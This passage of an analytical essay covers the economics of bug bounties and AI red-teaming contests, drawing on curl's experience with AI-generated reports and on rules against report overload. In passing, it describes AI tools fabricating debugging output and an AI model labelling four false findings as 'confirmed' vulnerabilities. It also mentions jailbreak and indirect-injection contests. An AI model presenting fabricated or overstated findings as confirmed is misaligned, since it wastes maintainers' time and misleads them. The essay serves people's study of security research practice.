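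Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate the headcount cost or the effort-linked cost of a real contest. For the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, admission and support would come to about $2,000 at $1 per entrant and $400,000 at $200. With computing at 2 to 10 cents an attempt, the two costs together could total between $38,000 and $580,000, about a fifth of the prize pool to more than three times the pool. Admission and support probably cost closer to the lower figure, because people registered through a website and most of them never won a prize that needed checking. The computing cost is harder to guess, because sponsors that develop models may have provided free access to them.

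## Programmes overwhelmed by reports and the rules tried in response

AI contests can judge most submissions by machine, but software bounties still rely on people to read reports. In 2025 and 2026, several bounties received more reports than their reviewers could handle. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, published figures throughout.

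### curl before and after it stopped paying

The curl project opened its bug bounty on the HackerOne platform in April 2019. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 each. The Stack found only $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne page, probably because the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, covered curl's rewards for many years.

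In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20 per cent of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obvious slop. They included human mistakes and probably AI errors that were harder to recognise.

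Bad reports can take a long time to disprove. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) describes one about curl that included a proof of concept and the output of a fake debugging session. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl.

According to Stenberg, three or four of the seven people on the security team each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. With one report in 20 valid, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3,000 to $24,000, several times the average reward even at the low end. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

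The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. By 12 February, Stenberg had noted fewer reports in his weekly email, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow had "dried out substantially". GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

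Reports then arrived faster than ever, and far more of them were valid. The table combines figures from several of Stenberg's posts, including *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). The weekly rate for 2024 follows from his later remark that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as they had that year.

| Period | Reward offered | Reports a week | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed a week |
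|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | about 1.5 | 15–16% | about 0.2 |
| 2025 | Yes | 2 to 4 | about 5% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| April 2026 | No | about 7 | 15–16% | about 1 |

### Why the end of rewards doesn't explain the change

Removing the money may not be what reduced the bad reports. The platform changed twice within a month, so February may have been quiet only because senders had not found the new address. AI tools also improved over the same period. When asked what the project had done to raise the quality of reports in March, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

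Other projects' experience supports Stenberg. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Most of these projects had not recently cancelled a bounty.

Rewards don't explain the earlier flood well either. Ruby, Node.js and Rails also paid bounties, but the number of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly in the year before curl's decision, according to HackerOne's figures. An audience member at Stenberg's talk in February, whose project had never offered a bounty, described a 600 per cent increase in such reports.

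The comparison shows that a well-known project can receive many valid reports without paying for them. We still don't know from it whether a reward would have brought more, or whether ending rewards in 2025, with the tools available that year, would have stopped the slop.

### The Internet Bug Bounty and Node.js

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026 but continued to process those it already had. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to InfoWorld, as quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

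The reason the fund gave was that researchers using AI were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, not that too many reports were invalid. Researchers had to report a flaw to the software's maintainers first, and could claim a reward only once the maintainers had confirmed it, fixed it and published a notice.

The fund gave 80 per cent of each reward to the finder and 20 per cent to the project. On a $1,000 reward, the maintainers would get $200. If they spent as long on reports as curl's team did in 2025, that $200 would cover 30 to 240 hours of reading, or from about $7 an hour down to less than $1, not counting time spent on repairs.

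Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, paused its bounty as a result. It had relied on the fund since 2016 and had no budget of its own for rewards, according to *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. The project still accepts and triages reports.

Node.js received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (Node.js, 2026) describes a rise in low-quality reports that exceeded what the team could handle. The project responded by restricting who could submit. It later lost its bounty rewards, but not because of the low-quality reports.

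### When valid reports outrun repairs

By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg said he was spending almost all his time checking claims, writing fixes, working out when each flaw entered the code and drafting public notices. An invalid report only needs checking, so the work per report can increase as report quality rises.

Stenberg reported in his weekly email of 26 June that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. He expected the October release, after a cycle of only six weeks, to fix 22. That is more than three a week, compared with about one a week in April.

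Better screening would not have solved this problem. If a team can repair two flaws a week and receives three valid reports a week, it will have 52 unrepaired flaws after a year, even if it never reads an invalid report. Attackers with the same tools may find those flaws too. In the net-benefit formula, *b* falls for any effort that produces findings the organiser can't act on. This is probably less of a problem for an AI developer who wants attack data, because it can use thousands of breaks in one round of training.

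curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg received one by private email and ignored it, and the maintainers returned to other work. They feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive on reopening, but Stenberg wrote in an email on 7 August that only seven had come in during the first week, about as many as in a normal week in April. One was a confirmed vulnerability. Some people may have reported their July findings elsewhere or lost interest, and others may not have looked for flaws that month.

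The relief was short, and by 5 September the team again had an "extensive queue", as Stenberg wrote in an email that day. Ten days later the team received a report of a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, though only under conditions very hard to meet. If the team had stopped accepting reports that month, it might have learned of the flaw weeks later.

From 26 October curl required researchers to file low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg estimates that over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He does not expect public handling to reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it. The rule gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. A bounty for biological jailbreaks could hardly copy it, since publishing the successful attacks might itself cause harm.

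### One sender, hundreds of reports

In October 2025 curl's team finished checking 809 potential problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had generated. Stenberg wrote in an email of 17 October that about 15 per cent were real. Most of these were ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. He named two people as his contacts for this work. By comparison, all the participants in curl's bounty together had sent almost 600 reports in more than six years.

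An organiser counting entrants would record two people here and miss nearly all the work they created. Similarly, most reports in the September queue came from Aisle alone.

The number of participants can also exaggerate how much searching takes place, since several people may give the same code to the same AI model. Stenberg finds that AI tools produce very detailed duplicates, and warns researchers that a project may have already seen their finding seven times. The team still has to read all seven reports.

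Tools that make reports easier to produce also raise the effort-linked cost, *a*. In the earlier example, the organiser paid $20 to process $50 worth of work, so *a* was 0.4. If a tool lets the same $50 of work produce ten times as many attempts and submissions, the organiser pays $200 and *a* becomes 4, even though the number of entrants and the dollar value of their effort have not changed. The contest is then worth running only if the extra submissions make each dollar of effort worth more than $4.

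One person may also open several accounts. In a lottery contest this doesn't help, because splitting the same effort among ten names leaves the person's share of the total effort unchanged. But when overloaded judges pick some winners at random, each extra account raises the person's expected winnings. In the earlier example with 464 entrants, the random part of the award was worth about $150 per account, however little work its owner did.

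An organiser therefore needs to forecast reports and reviewing hours as well as entrants. It could judge how widely people are searching by counting distinct findings and the different methods behind them.

### How carefully researchers check their findings

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, models how invalid reports result from the way researchers divide their time. Researchers spend *t* hours searching for flaws and *v* hours checking what they find. Searching produces *D(t)* possible flaws, of which a fraction *Φ* are real, and each further hour of searching produces fewer than the last. Researchers discard the possible flaws that checking shows to be false and report the rest, including any they haven't checked.

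If a valid report earns a bounty *b* and an hour is worth *W*, their gain is

*bΦD(t) − W(t + v)*

Here *b* means the bounty, not the value of effort. Checking takes time but doesn't increase the number of real flaws, and researchers lose nothing by sending an invalid report. They therefore don't check their findings, and the organisation pays to process every false one.

An accuracy threshold changes this by accepting reports only from people who keep a minimum share *α* of their reports valid. To meet it, they have to check

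*D(t)(α − Φ)/(α(1 − Φ))*

of their findings. Suppose that they have 100 possible flaws, of which 20 are real, and the threshold is one half. They must check 75. On average they confirm 15 of those and discard 60, then send the 15 along with the 25 they did not check. The organisation receives 40 reports, 20 of them valid.

The threshold also makes searching less rewarding, because each new finding brings more checking. Suppose *D(t)* is 10√*t*, the bounty is $500, an hour is worth $50, and each check takes the same time.

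| Policy | Hours spent searching | Valid reports | Invalid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Threshold of one half, 12 minutes per check | 86 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Threshold of one half, one hour per check | 39 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If processing a report costs $100 and a check takes 12 minutes, the threshold saves $6,300 but loses 1.5 valid reports. It is worth having unless a valid report brings the organisation more than $4,200 beyond the bounty. If a check takes an hour, the threshold saves $7,500 but loses 7.5 valid reports, and that break-even value falls to $1,000. Strict accuracy rules therefore suit programmes where researchers can check their findings quickly or where a missed flaw does little damage.

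Laszka and colleagues also propose rewarding accuracy, which would let each researcher choose how much to check their findings instead of holding everyone to one standard. Researchers who can test findings quickly would then check more than those who can't.

The model fits curl in 2025 better than curl in 2026. It predicts that nobody will search without a bounty, yet hundreds of reports arrived. It leaves out public credit, enjoyment and the wish to help. AI tools have also changed the model's inputs. Stenberg reports that producing a working demonstration of a flaw, once a hard part of a researcher's job, now takes "a prompt or two". When checking takes less effort, fewer good reports are lost to a threshold.

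### What each rule changes

Rules against overload can reduce the number of entrants, reduce the work each one takes to handle, or help the judges keep rewarding real effort. The table shows each rule's intended effect.

| Rule | Number of entrants | Cost per entrant | Reward for effort | Whom it may wrongly keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Lowers it | Lowers it, since people send fewer weak reports | Protects it if judges become less busy | People with little money or no suitable way to pay |
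| Submission limit | Little change | Lowers it | Protects it from floods, but caps prolific entrants | Those with many valid findings |
| Reputation threshold | Lowers it | Lowers it | Protects it for those admitted | Newcomers and people who work under new names |
| Invitation | Lowers it most directly | Raises vetting cost, lowers judging cost | Protects it for those invited | Capable people unknown to the organiser |
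| Qualifying round | Lowers the number who reach human judges | Lowers it after the round | Protects it in the final round | Specialists whose skill the test misses, and latecomers |
| Automatic judging | No direct change | Lowers it | Protects it if the judge is accurate | People with findings the program can't recognise |

Before ending its rewards, curl tried milder measures. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat, but not enough.

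### Fees and deposits

Schechter proposed making testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues later wrote that nobody had adopted the proposal because it would deter too many people. Stenberg rejected a fee for reports to curl because international payments, refunds and disputes would create work, and because some people with real findings would not pay.

The deposit needed to deter weak reports rises with the reward. At curl's average reward of $1,150, a report with a 5 per cent chance of success was worth about $57 to its sender, so a refundable deposit would have had to exceed $60 to make it unprofitable. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for a real bug. That would deter anyone with less than an even chance of success, but $20 would not attract professionals.

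A deposit also deters only people who know their report is weak. Stenberg believes that many senders of slop thought they were helping, because they trusted what the AI told them. They would expect to get their money back. In theory, a deposit would therefore work better against deliberate spam than against honest mistakes, but no programme described here has tested it on either.

### Limits on submissions

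Limiting the number of reports per entrant reduces the reading each entrant can cause. In the earlier illustration, where every entrant sent 15 low-effort reports, the best number of entrants was 14. A limit of five reports each would lower *k* from $500 to $300 and raise the best number to 18. An organiser can therefore admit more people, provided that entrants can't get round the limit by opening more accounts.

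A limit on submissions could stop the most productive entrants. In Gray Swan's indirect injection contest, 50 people made about 88 per cent of the attempts, so a limit low enough to matter would have mainly restricted them. An organiser could start everyone with a low limit and raise it after each valid finding. In his list of features for a reporting system, Stenberg asks for adjustable limits on how often people can submit and how old their accounts must be.

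### Reputation and invitation

HackerOne has let organisations limit submissions and set a minimum reputation for participants, measured by a score called Signal that reflects the quality of a person's past reports. Laszka and colleagues cite the company's claim that these measures together reduced invalid reports from 54 to around 25 per cent of submissions. "Invalid" here means irrelevant, false or out of scope, and does not include duplicates.

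The percentages don't show how many valid reports the rules prevented. Before the rules, 46 of every 100 reports were valid. If all 46 still arrived, an invalid share of 25 per cent would mean that about 15 invalid reports remained. The share would be the same if only 23 valid reports and about eight invalid ones arrived, but half the valid reports would be lost. HackerOne's figure also has no comparison group and doesn't separate the effects of the two rules.

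In early 2026 Node.js began to require a Signal score of at least 1.0. At first, newcomers without a score could still send a limited number of reports. From 19 February they could not report through HackerOne at all and had to contact the security team on Slack. Node.js did not explain the change, but the exemption for newcomers had an obvious weakness, since anyone could open a new account to get around the score requirement. The project has not published how many valid reports it received before and after, so the effect on real findings is unknown.

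Stenberg reports that most people who send reports to a project like curl are doing so for the first time. Some have a record elsewhere, but many don't, so a strict threshold would lose the fresh ideas that Maillart and colleagues consider the main benefit of recruiting newcomers. The Slack route reduces that loss, but it also moves some of the sorting back to the staff.

Laszka and colleagues treat invitation-only programmes as another form of accuracy threshold, since organisers choose people with good records. Invitation also prevents the new-account problem, because the organiser decides who gets access. The drawback is having fewer participants, which matters more when a search needs many people. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues in which 30 people looked for seven flaws in a small web application. Nobody found all seven, but a random 15 of them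 would together have found every flaw about 95 per cent of the time, so 15 invited people could have been enough for that application. A large AI system has far more places to search, and 15 invited people with similar backgrounds would do worse than a random 15.

### Qualifying rounds

A qualifying round tests people on the task itself instead of judging them by their record. Anyone can enter, a program judges the first round, and only those who pass can send work to human reviewers. If each person still sent 15 reports, letting through only 50 of 464 entrants would cut the cost of reading from $139,200 to $15,000. People who pass may also send better reports, though that depends on the test.

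The planted flaw that Gersbach and colleagues propose could serve as such a test. It would have to resemble the real task, because someone who can repeat a known jailbreak may not be able to find a new one. People may also use AI agents to pass a simple test, even if they can't judge the reports those agents write later. There is much less evidence for qualifying rounds in bounties than for reputation rules, and neither curl nor Node.js has published a trial of a qualifying round.

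### Automatic judging

Build It, Break It, Fix It, a secure-programming contest designed by researchers at the University of Maryland, shows how little work judging can take when a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Teams wrote software to a common specification, then attacked one another's work. The contest had 68 teams and 24,796 test cases, but needed only one full-time organiser and two part-time judges. Reading the test cases by hand, at 12 minutes each, would have taken almost 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

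Attackers had to submit each flaw as a test that a computer could run. For ordinary errors, the system compared the result with that of the organisers' own version of the software. Teams then repaired their programs, and if one repair made several tests pass, the organisers counted those tests as a single flaw. Teams had a reason to find duplicates because they lost fewer points if they had fewer distinct flaws. Human judges mainly checked whether each repair addressed only one flaw.

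The curl project similarly runs about 200 automatic checks on a proposed code change before a maintainer has to look at it, and Stenberg had not seen the flood of poor submissions there that he saw in security reports. Reports are harder to filter because someone has to judge what counts as a security problem. A program can confirm that curl crashes, but a person still has to decide whether the crash could harm anyone or is already covered by a warning in the documentation.

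AI tools don't yet make that decision reliably. In May 2026 Stenberg received an analysis of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why an organiser should not let the tool that finds flaws also decide which ones earn a reward.

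Red-teaming contests can copy the Maryland method most easily when success is an action, such as an agent sending a file to the wrong address. No reference program can check a jailbreak that produces dangerous advice, so a language model or an expert has to assess the answer. Entrants may then learn to tailor their submissions to the automatic judge, while those with unusual but valid findings have to rely on appeals.
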